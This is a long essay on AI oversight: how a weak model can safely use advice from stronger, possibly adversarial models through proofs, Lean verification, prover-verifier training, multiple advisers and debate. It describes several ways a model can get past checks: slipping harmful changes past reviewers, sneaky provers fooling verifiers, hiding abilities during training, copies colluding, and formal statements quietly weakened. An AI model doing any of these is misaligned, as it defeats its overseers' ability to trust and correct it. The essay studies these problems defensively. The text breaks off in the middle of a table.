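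Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that for any prior below one half there are costs at which this happens, even when receivers differ slightly in how much certainty they require. It does not happen in every model. In one they cite, by Matysková and Montes (2023), the sender provides information for free, and a lower cost of information never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions.

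A strong model's ordinary comments take it almost no effort to produce, so they fit that second model better in this respect. Lukyanov and Safaryan's result is more relevant to evidence that takes substantial work, such as a thorough test suite or a detailed account of a change's risks. If a developer rewards the strong model for approvals and penalizes it for computing time, giving the weak model a scanner that takes little compute could make the penalty for producing such evidence larger than the reward. The developer can prevent this by rewarding the evidence separately, or by refusing to review any change that lacks it.

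## Can the weak model demand proof instead of advice?

A weak model that checks only part of the advice can miss a single serious flaw, and the threat of an audit does not deter a strong model that needs to succeed only once. The weak model can avoid both problems by acting only on claims that the strong model proves.

In the code-review example, the weak model would approve a change only if the strong model proved it sound. An adversary can't prove that a harmful change is sound. The worst it can do is prove nothing, and the weak model then blocks every change, as it would without advice. If a truthful adviser can prove that each sound change is sound, the guaranteed payoff is α × 0.8 + (1 − α) × 0. This is never negative, so the rule is safe for any α, however much damage a harmful change would do. Its usefulness depends on how much the strong model can prove and whether the weak model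 can check the proofs.

### Why silence is bad news

When an adviser could prove a claim, its silence is also informative. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that an adviser will reveal everything if it can prove any true claim but no false one. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) explains this argument, known as *unravelling*, and the conditions it needs.

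Suppose a piece of code has a quality of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely, and the weak model grants it a level of access equal to its expected quality. The strong model always wants as much access as possible, so its unproved claims would convey nothing. But it can prove the true quality at no cost:

1. If the strong model never proved anything, the weak model would always grant 0.5. The strong model therefore does better to prove the quality of the best code and get 0.8.
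2. Silence then means that the quality is 0.2 or 0.5, so the weak model grants 0.35. The strong model now does better to prove the middle quality too.
3. Silence now means that the quality is 0.2, and the weak model grants 0.2.

The argument fails if the weak model doesn't know what evidence the strong model has. Suppose the strong model has conclusive test results with probability q, and otherwise knows nothing about the quality. If its results are bad, it can now stay silent and pass for a model without results. It still proves a quality of 0.5 or 0.8 when it can. The weak model's estimate after silence is then

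[(1 − q) × 0.5 + (q/3) × 0.2] / [(1 − q) + q/3].

| Chance q that the adviser has results | Estimate after silence | Share of silences that hide a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.275 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.425 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.489 | 4% |

At q = 50%, the worst code gets more than twice the access it should have. The developer can largely prevent this by logging every test that the strong model runs and giving the weak model the log, so that it has a record of which results exist. The log would not include flaws that the strong model found just by reading the code.

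Unravelling can also fail when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the weak model approves code if its expected quality is above 0.6. If the strong model proves only that the quality is "at least 0.5", the expected quality is 0.65 and the weak model approves. The strong model gains nothing by being more precise about the best code, which is approved anyway. The weak model's average gain over the 0.6 threshold is then 0.033 per piece of code, half of what it would be if the strong model revealed everything.

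Titova and Zhang show that full revelation is also an equilibrium here, with a receiver who is sceptical of vague statements. If the weak model treats "at least 0.5" as 0.5, the strong model has to prove the exact quality of its best code to get it approved. A developer can bring about this better outcome by building this rule into the weak model.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Proof helps a weak model only if checking a proof takes less ability than finding it. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how large the difference can be.

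Suppose the strong model claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The schoolbook method of computing this product takes n³ multiplications. Even the fastest known method, which OpenAI released in October 2026, takes about n^2.25 steps, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists. Freivalds' test takes only about n² steps:

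1. Choose a vector r at random, with each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A to get A(Br), and compute Cr.
3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of A(Br) − Cr is then d·r_j plus terms that do not depend on r_j. This sum cannot be zero for both r_j = 0 and r_j = 1, whatever the other terms add up to. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k trials with fresh random vectors all miss it with probability at most 2^−k.

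For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the strong model reports a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the test misses it.

For n = 1,000, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty trials of Freivalds' test take at most 60 million and accept a wrong product less than once in a million times. If C had a single wrong entry, checking one random entry would find it only once in a million times. Freivalds' test is much more likely to catch the error because each trial combines all the entries in each row.

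The strong model must deliver C before the weak model chooses r. If the strong model had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put its error in the second column of C and always pass.

If the weak model could check the soundness of code this reliably, a harmful change would pass with probability ε = 2^−20. Using the proofs would then be worthwhile if αG exceeds (1 − α)εL. In the earlier example where a harmful change causes a loss of 10,000, the required α would fall from 0.998 to 0.0005. But an adversary that could submit a million false proofs might get about one accepted, so the weak model should limit repeated attempts or run more trials.

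### What interactive proofs promise

An *interactive proof* extends this idea to much harder claims by letting the weak side ask questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines it as a protocol between a weak verifier, which must work quickly and may use random numbers, and a prover with unlimited computing power. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

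One such protocol, called sum-check, lets the weak model verify how many settings of a list of switches satisfy a condition. For example, there might be two switches, each 0 or 1, and the condition that at least one is 1. The formula g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Three settings satisfy the condition, but the strong model claims that four do.

1. The weak model asks for the formula g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is really X + 1. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 have to add up to the claimed total of 4, so the strong model must send a false formula, such as 2X + 1.
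2. The weak model picks a random number, say 5. The false formula gives 11 instead of 6, so the strong model must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11.
3. The weak model asks for g(5, X), which is really 5 − 4X. To reach a total of 11, the strong model must lie again, for example with X + 5.
4. The weak model picks another random number, say 3. The false formula gives 8. The weak model computes g(5, 3) = −7 itself and rejects the claim.

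A lie goes undetected in a round only if the true and false formulas agree at the random number chosen. With 100 switches, there are 2^100 settings, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the formulas have degree d and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a false claim about n switches goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. For n = 100, d = 300 and p near 2^61, this bound is about 1 in 10^14.

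Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time (this is the theorem IP = PSPACE). An honest prover might need that much time too, so *How to Avoid Debate* considers *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover needs only a reasonable amount of time and the verifier's time grows little faster than the length of its input. These proofs are still sound against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. Related protocols called *arguments* are sound only against provers with limited computing time. They suit an untrusted strong model less well, because the developer may underestimate what the model can compute.

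All these guarantees assume that the verifier follows the protocol correctly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model verifier may overlook a flawed argument or reject a good one when it is near the limit of its competence. Repeating Freivalds' test with a new random vector gives it another chance to catch an error, but a language model that lacks the knowledge to recognise a flaw will probably miss it every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore drops the assumption that the rounds of questioning are independent. When ordinary software can check a claim, the weak model should use it instead of checking the claim itself.

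### Machine-checked mathematics

Lean is a programming language that people and AI systems use to write mathematics a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof. The kernel cannot find proofs itself, and its result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so it is close to an ideal recipient of advice from an untrusted source.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written Lean proof that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n switches meets a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some constant c above 0 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster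 algorithm without human input.

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but people must still judge whether that statement means what they think it means. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the two laboratories' Lean files with their papers. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n/√log n), but its Lean file proves a slightly weaker bound of 2^O(n (log log n)²/√log n). Either bound refutes the hypothesis. Both files measured time on a theoretical machine instead of an ordinary computer, and an independent researcher later reported checks that close this gap. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, but kept the file containing the statement short enough for a person to read.

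Small errors in a formal statement can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Some statements are also very hard to read. The one for the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

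A strong model that writes both the statement and the proof could prove something easier than it claims. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this deliberately with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, he required their sum minus that number to be zero. Lean rounds negative differences up to zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upward, and all six proof checkers accepted the result. Testing the statement on the number 20 revealed the trick. A weak model could run such tests too, but it is safer for the developer to write the statement and ask the strong model only for the proof.

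When the proof checker Lean verifies a strong model's proof, it does not check the model's explanation in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can turn a written argument into a different one that Lean accepts. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A weak model can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked, but it shouldn't assume that the accompanying explanation is correct or reuse its steps elsewhere.

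The kernel can also contain bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let through a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. Lean's developers fixed it within days. Lean now comes with several independent checkers, including one whose design has a proof of consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used that checker on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

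Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena blogger could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. *Prover-verifier training* tries to make such reasoning easier to check by training a strong model to convince a weaker one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested it at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems with known answers, using models from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two steps:

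1. The researchers trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a large prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned its reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that did.

In the next round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the earlier provers' solutions, including the sneaky ones. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find errors that the verifier missed. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

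Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in these two cases.

Training Kirchner and colleagues' prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. In their experiment the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model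 trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' prover. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They also note that their single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

Unlike Freivalds' test, this training gives no upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. Verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's computing power withstood all the attacks after the first round, but those with 1/1,000 remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The researchers stress that their attacks were far from exhaustive. A strong model that concealed its ability during training could withhold its most convincing false arguments until afterward, and the verifier would never have learned to spot them.

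### When a correct proof is not enough

Most advice can't be proved correct because it has no formal specification. A developer can specify that a program sorts a list correctly, but specifying that "this change is safe" would require listing every kind of harm that matters. Even a simple specification can miss a bug. In the Django case from the beginning, the strong model could have correctly proved that its patch accepts only values equal to "true" or "false", and the patch would still have let the number 1 through.

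A strong model can also mislead by choosing which facts to show. Suppose again that 20% of changes are harmful. A sound change passes each test with probability 0.95 and a harmful one with probability 0.5, independently for each test. If the strong model runs ten tests and shows the weak model one that passed, the probability of harm stays at about 20%, because 99.9% of harmful changes pass at least one of ten tests.

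If the weak model chooses one test itself and the change passes, the probability of harm falls to about 12%. If the change passes a second such test, the probability falls to 6.5%, which is low enough to approve it. The weak model can also choose which claims the strong model must prove, but it has to identify the right ones. A strong model could prove that a program never crashes and never reveals a password, yet not mention a flaw that neither claim covers.

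## Does a second untrusted adviser help?

Developers can easily get a second strong model, from another company or by running another copy of the first. It might point out flaws that the first model's proofs do not cover, but it is no more trustworthy. Whether it helps depends mainly on how the two models' aims relate.

### Two advisers on one scale

In the earlier access example, a single adviser whose preferred level is 0.1 above the right level θ can credibly signal only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the developer's average loss is 0.031.

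Now there is a second adviser, whose ideal grant is 0.1 below the developer's. The first adviser says whether θ is above 0.2. The second hears this and says whether θ is above 0.8. The weak model then grants the middle of the remaining range, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Neither adviser gains by lying, because each is indifferent between the two nearest grants at its threshold. The first adviser's ideal grant at θ = 0.2 is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, and the second's at θ = 0.8 is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. The average loss falls to (0.2³ + 0.6³ + 0.2³)/12, or about 0.019.

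In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) prove that two informed experts never reveal everything they know to a decision maker who consults them one after the other. A second expert helps if the two have opposite biases, but not if both are biased in the same direction, because the second can then confirm the first one's exaggeration. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, the decision maker may learn everything.

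The result for advisers with the same bias changes if they report separately and cannot coordinate. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit Krishna and Morgan with a simple rule for this case: follow the lower of the two reports. Suppose θ is 0.4 and both advisers want 0.1 more than that. If one reports 0.5 while the other reports 0.4, the weak model still grants 0.4. If one reports less than 0.4, the weak model grants that lower amount, which is further from what the adviser wants. So each adviser does best by telling the truth, as long as it expects the other to.

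But both advisers would gain if they agreed to report 0.5. A weak model that expects such agreements is in the same position as one with a single adviser whose bias is 0.1.

| Biases of the advisers | How they report | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 only | alone | 0.031 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | one after the other | 0.019 |
| +0.1 and +0.1 | one after the other | 0.031 |
| +0.1 and +0.1 | separately, without coordinating | 0 |
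| +0.1 and +0.1 | separately, after coordinating | 0.031 |

Advisers with opposite biases can also reveal everything in separate reports, but only if the weak model changes the grant sharply when the reports differ slightly. Suppose the upward-biased adviser reports 0.51 and the other reports 0.50. Either could be lying. If θ is really 0.50, the first adviser would gain from any grant between 0.50 and 0.70. If θ is 0.51, the second would gain from any grant between 0.31 and 0.51. To deter both lies, the weak model would have to grant at most 0.31 or at least 0.70, although the reports differ by only 0.01. One honest rounding error would then do more harm than the advice did good. Under the lower-report rule, a small error changes the grant only slightly.

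### Asking each adviser the right question

A second adviser can be much more useful when a decision involves more than one quantity, as most do. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proves that a receiver with more than one adviser can then typically learn everything, however large the conflicts of interest are. The receiver lets each adviser influence the decision only in a direction in which that adviser has no conflict with the receiver.

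Suppose a piece of code needs file access f and network access n, and the developer's loss is the sum of the squared errors in the two grants. Adviser A wants 0.2 more file access than the developer but agrees about network access. Adviser B wants 0.1 more of both. The weak model should ask A for the total, f + n, and B for the file access, f. It then grants the file access that B reports, and the rest of A's total as network access.

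- If B reports the truth, A's report changes only the network access. A has no bias there, so it tells the truth.
- If A reports the truth, B can only move access from one kind to the other. If B raises f by t, n falls by t, and B's loss is (t − 0.1)² + (t + 0.1)² = 2t² + 0.02. This is smallest at t = 0, so B tells the truth too.

If the code needs f = 0.5 and n = 0.4, A reports 0.9, B reports 0.5, and the weak model grants exactly what the code needs. B would give the same answer even if its bias were ten times as large, because it would lose as much network access as it gained in file access.

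The weak model has to match its questions to the advisers' biases. If it asked B for the network access and A for the file access, A would add 0.2 and B would add 0.1. The method also fails if both advisers are biased in the same direction. Two copies of B would both tell the truth about how to split a given total, but neither would have a reason to report the total truthfully. This resembles the earlier result on rankings, in which a biased adviser could credibly compare two items but not rate either one.

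Meyer and colleagues examine two further problems. The first is that the grants have limits. If the code needs 0.5 of file access and no network access, B might report 0.6 for file access. To keep to A's total, the weak model would then have to grant −0.1 of network access, which is impossible. If it granted 0.6 and 0 instead, B would gain from its lie. The weak model can remove that gain by cutting file access back to A's total of 0.5. Meyer and colleagues give a general rule of this kind that makes full honesty an equilibrium whenever any rule can.

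The other problem is that the weak model may not know the directions of the biases. If B is actually biased toward 0.2 more file access and 0.1 more network access, its best lie shifts 0.05 from network to files. The error is half the difference between the two biases, so a slight misjudgment of B's aims does little harm. But a model with hidden aims might have a quite different bias from the one the developer assumes, and the weak model would then ask the wrong questions.

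### When the advisers' biases cancel out

The developer may not need to match questions to biases if it can find models whose biases offset one another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems. Each system aims for good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors a system, the average of the systems' aims is the doctor's aim, because any sale one company gains is lost by another.

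More precisely, their condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' payoffs, with no negative weights, equals the user's payoff up to a constant and a small error. In the access example, advisers with biases of +0.1 and −0.1 satisfy it:

½[−(a − θ − 0.1)²] + ½[−(a − θ + 0.1)²] = −(a − θ)² − 0.01.

Biases of +0.1 and +0.3 do not satisfy it, since no such weights make them cancel.

In the simplest case, any one adviser knows enough to lead the user to the best action. If the user is doing worse than that action allows, any adviser could switch to telling the user everything relevant, which would raise the weighted sum of the advisers' payoffs. At least one adviser would therefore gain by switching, so the situation is not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, then, the user does as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

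This argument assumes that the advisers commit to conversation policies and that the user knows those policies, which is a lot to require of a weak model facing a strong one. The condition on the advisers' aims is easier to test. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent a human and 100 rephrasings of it to represent imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination of ratings from the rephrased prompts came much closer to the original ratings than those from any single rephrasing did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and opinion polls.

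Errors from rephrasing a prompt tend to cancel because the rephrasings scatter around the original, but errors that all the models share don't cancel. If training gives every available model a preference for having its code approved, every weighted combination of those models has that preference too.

### Copies and collusion

A second adviser protects against an adversary only if the two are unlikely to both be adversaries. In the earlier high-stakes example, 95% of changes are sound and worth 1 each, and each harmful change loses 1,000. If there is one adviser, and it is truthful with probability 0.9, following it guarantees a payoff of only 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 50, or about −4.1, so the weak model should ignore the advice.

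Suppose instead that the weak model consults two such advisers and approves a change only if both recommend it. If exactly one is an adversary, it can block every sound change, but the other blocks every harmful one, so the guaranteed payoff is 0. If the advisers' alignments are independent, both are adversaries only 1% of the time. The guaranteed payoff overall is then 0.81 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 50, or about +0.27, which makes the advice worth using.

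If the second adviser is a copy of the first, the payoff stays at −4.1. If the two are neither copies nor fully independent, the rule is safe only if the chance that both are adversaries is below about 1.5%. So if one adviser is an adversary, the chance that the other is one too must be no more than about 15%. Models from different companies share much of their training data and many of their training methods, so a developer would need good evidence to assume a chance that low.

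Adding more advisers does not solve this problem. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves that with three or more advisers there is always an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth, whatever their biases. If all but one agree, the receiver can disregard the one that differs, so nobody gains by lying alone. But the result does not cover lies that several advisers coordinate.

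*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) examines which ways of consulting advisers still work when the advisers can coordinate like this. In the model, the receiver chooses between two actions, and advisers lose more from a lie the further it is from the truth. They can discuss their plans beforehand but cannot make binding promises. Vaccari calls an arrangement *efficient* if it has an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth and the receiver always chooses correctly. Consulting a single adviser is never efficient. Collecting separate reports from two advisers can be efficient, but the truthful equilibria break down when the advisers can discuss their plans. Public reports from advisers with similar aims fail for the same reason. The only simple arrangement that remains efficient is to consult two advisers with opposed aims publicly, one after the other.

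In code review, let θ be the amount by which a change's quality exceeds the developer's standard, so changes with a negative θ should be blocked. An advocate always wants approval and a critic always wants rejection. Suppose each would misreport θ by up to 0.3, but no more, to get its way. The advocate reports first. If it reports a negative θ, the weak model blocks the change. If it reports a positive θ, the weak model approves the change unless the critic then reports −0.3 or less.

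- If θ is really 0.1, the critic would have to lie by 0.4 to get the change blocked, which is not worth the cost.
- If θ is really −0.1 and the advocate claims 0.1, the critic can report −0.3. This is a lie of only 0.2, so it is worth the cost, and the weak model blocks the change. The advocate has then paid for its lie and gained nothing, so it tells the truth in the first place.

In equilibrium neither adviser lies, and they cannot collude, because any change in the decision that helps one hurts the other.

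The order of the reports matters because, if both advisers reported at the same time, the critic would have to exaggerate about every slightly substandard change in case the advocate was lying about it. Vaccari also finds that no arrangement is efficient without lying costs, which in practice would have to come from audits and penalties like those discussed earlier.

The critic's actual goal must also be to block the change. If a developer prompts one copy of a model to defend a change and another to attack it, the copies have opposed roles but still share any hidden goal. They may be able to coordinate without communicating, by each predicting what the other will do. Vaccari's model also covers only a single decision. Over many reviews, even advisers with opposed goals might cooperate, with the critic overlooking a flaw now in return for a concession later.

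### Rewards that depend on the other adviser

A developer that trains both models can try to create opposition between them by tying each model's reward to what the other does. Bergemann and colleagues analyse two such schemes.

In the first, called *coupled rewards*, two models each choose an action that should equal θ. Their biases are unknown, but one is a known decreasing function of the other, so the two pull in opposite directions. The rewards depend only on the difference between the two actions. In the simplest case, the biases are exactly opposite and the rewards amount to a penalty for disagreement. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, the models would choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2 without the penalty. If each loses 4.5 times the squared difference between the actions, they choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, and the developer's total loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. A heavier penalty brings both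 closer to θ.

If both biases were +0.2, both models would choose θ + 0.2 and incur no penalty because their choices matched. The scheme therefore depends on the known relationship between the biases, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the general case as an open problem.

In the second scheme, *peer scoring*, the developer rewards a report according to how well it predicts the other model's report. One of Bergemann and colleagues' examples can be adapted to code review. Half of all changes are sound, and neither reviewer finds a flaw in them. The other half have a flaw, which exactly one of the two reviewers finds. A reviewer that finds nothing should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the other finding nothing, while a reviewer that finds a flaw should be certain that the other found nothing. Each report thus implies a probability for each possible report from the other reviewer.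 The developer's score for a report is twice the probability it implies for the other reviewer's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it implies.

| Own report | Other reports "clean" | Other reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that has found no flaw has an expected score of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents one. A reviewer that has found a flaw has an expected score of 1 if it reports it and 7/9 if it hides it. In both cases, honesty raises the expected score by 2/9. If a model would gain g in some other way from a false report, the developer can make honesty at least as attractive by multiplying the scores by 4.5g, without needing to find out whether the change was sound.

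The scheme assumes that the developer knows what each finding implies about the other reviewer's findings, that different findings imply different things, and that the developer can raise rewards without limit at no cost. Even then, collusion can defeat it, because two reviewers that always say "clean" each earn about 0.78, compared with an average of 0.67 if both are honest. Each could earn still more by breaking the agreement and reporting a flaw. That incentive might keep independent models from colluding, but it would not stop two copies that always follow the same policy.

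Bergemann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to deceive and then trained them on answers ranked by peer scores. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first. In this version of peer scoring, a separate expert model supplies the expected relationship between answers. Peer scoring worked better when the scored models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for a weak model that has to oversee strong ones.

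### Debate and consultancy

AI safety researchers mostly study two advisers through *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each tries only to win, so debate is a game between two senders with exactly opposed payoffs. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, a single strong model argues for one answer, which is close to cheap talk from one sender.

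If the judge could not check anything, debate would be useless for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an advocate always wants a change approved, a critic always wants it rejected, and neither is penalized for anything it says. Their messages together determine the chance of approval. Both can send the same messages and want the same outcomes whether the change is sound or harmful, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. The chance of approval in equilibrium is therefore the same for sound and harmful changes.

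How well debate works depends on what the judge can check. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, because the critic can show the judge the weakest point of a long argument.

Suppose the advocate gives the answer to a 1,000-step calculation and writes down the result of each step. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. The critic repeats the calculation and names the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If only one step were wrong, a judge that checked a step at random would find the error 1 time in 1,000.

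Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a formal version of this idea. In their protocols, the honest side can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the calculation is. In one of their examples, people could help train models that write legal contracts by reading only a few sentences of each contract. The results also cover human judgements that vary at random.

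Simpler forms of debate fail when the honest side cannot find the error. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, but the advocate claims that it is prime. The advocate divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. The critic can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but it cannot say which range contains a factor without factoring the number, which may take too long. An argument with a flaw that neither side can locate is called an *obfuscated argument*. *How to Avoid Debate* treats it as one of the main limitations of debate and uses it to motivate interactive proofs with a single prover.

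*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes the critic's task. The advocate, now called the prover, again splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, now called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to choose a false one. If one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each one 99%. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is badly wrong, because it cannot find the flaw either. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

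The guarantee requires *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not change much if the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. The argument about the 100 ranges is not stable, since a single false claim overturns it. Arguments that software is secure often have the same structure, because any single flaw can make the software insecure. An honest model might therefore be unable to find a stable argument that a change is safe, even when it is.

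All these theorems also assume that the judge makes no systematic mistakes a debater could exploit, and that at least one debater is trying to make the truth win.

### Experiments in which the judge can see everything

The experiment closest to code review is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. Another instance of the same model, the critic, then decided whether it agreed with the solution. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic. In both conditions, the judge could see the whole problem and solution, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

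Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 for "correct" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right and the share of correct solutions that the judge recognises. The F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

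The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns cover the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
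| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, and the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also checked less often once a critic was added, and tended to summarise its objections as one opinion among others. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for success. With only five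 pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell whether success depended on the critic's advantage and the judge's checking or on differences in general ability.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges reject more incorrect solutions. The share of incorrect solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. For a developer that fears harmful changes more than lost work, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct solutions.

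Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer could therefore ask for a single independent critique instead of running a full debate.

### Experiments with people and weaker models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In debate, two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. In consultancy, one instance argued for one of the statements, whether true or false. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the arguments. The researchers recruited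 the human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. This improvement is real but modest, since guessing would achieve 50%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the votes of several people were combined, with more weight given to the confident ones, accuracy rose further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

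Weaker language models benefited less. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not instruct them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
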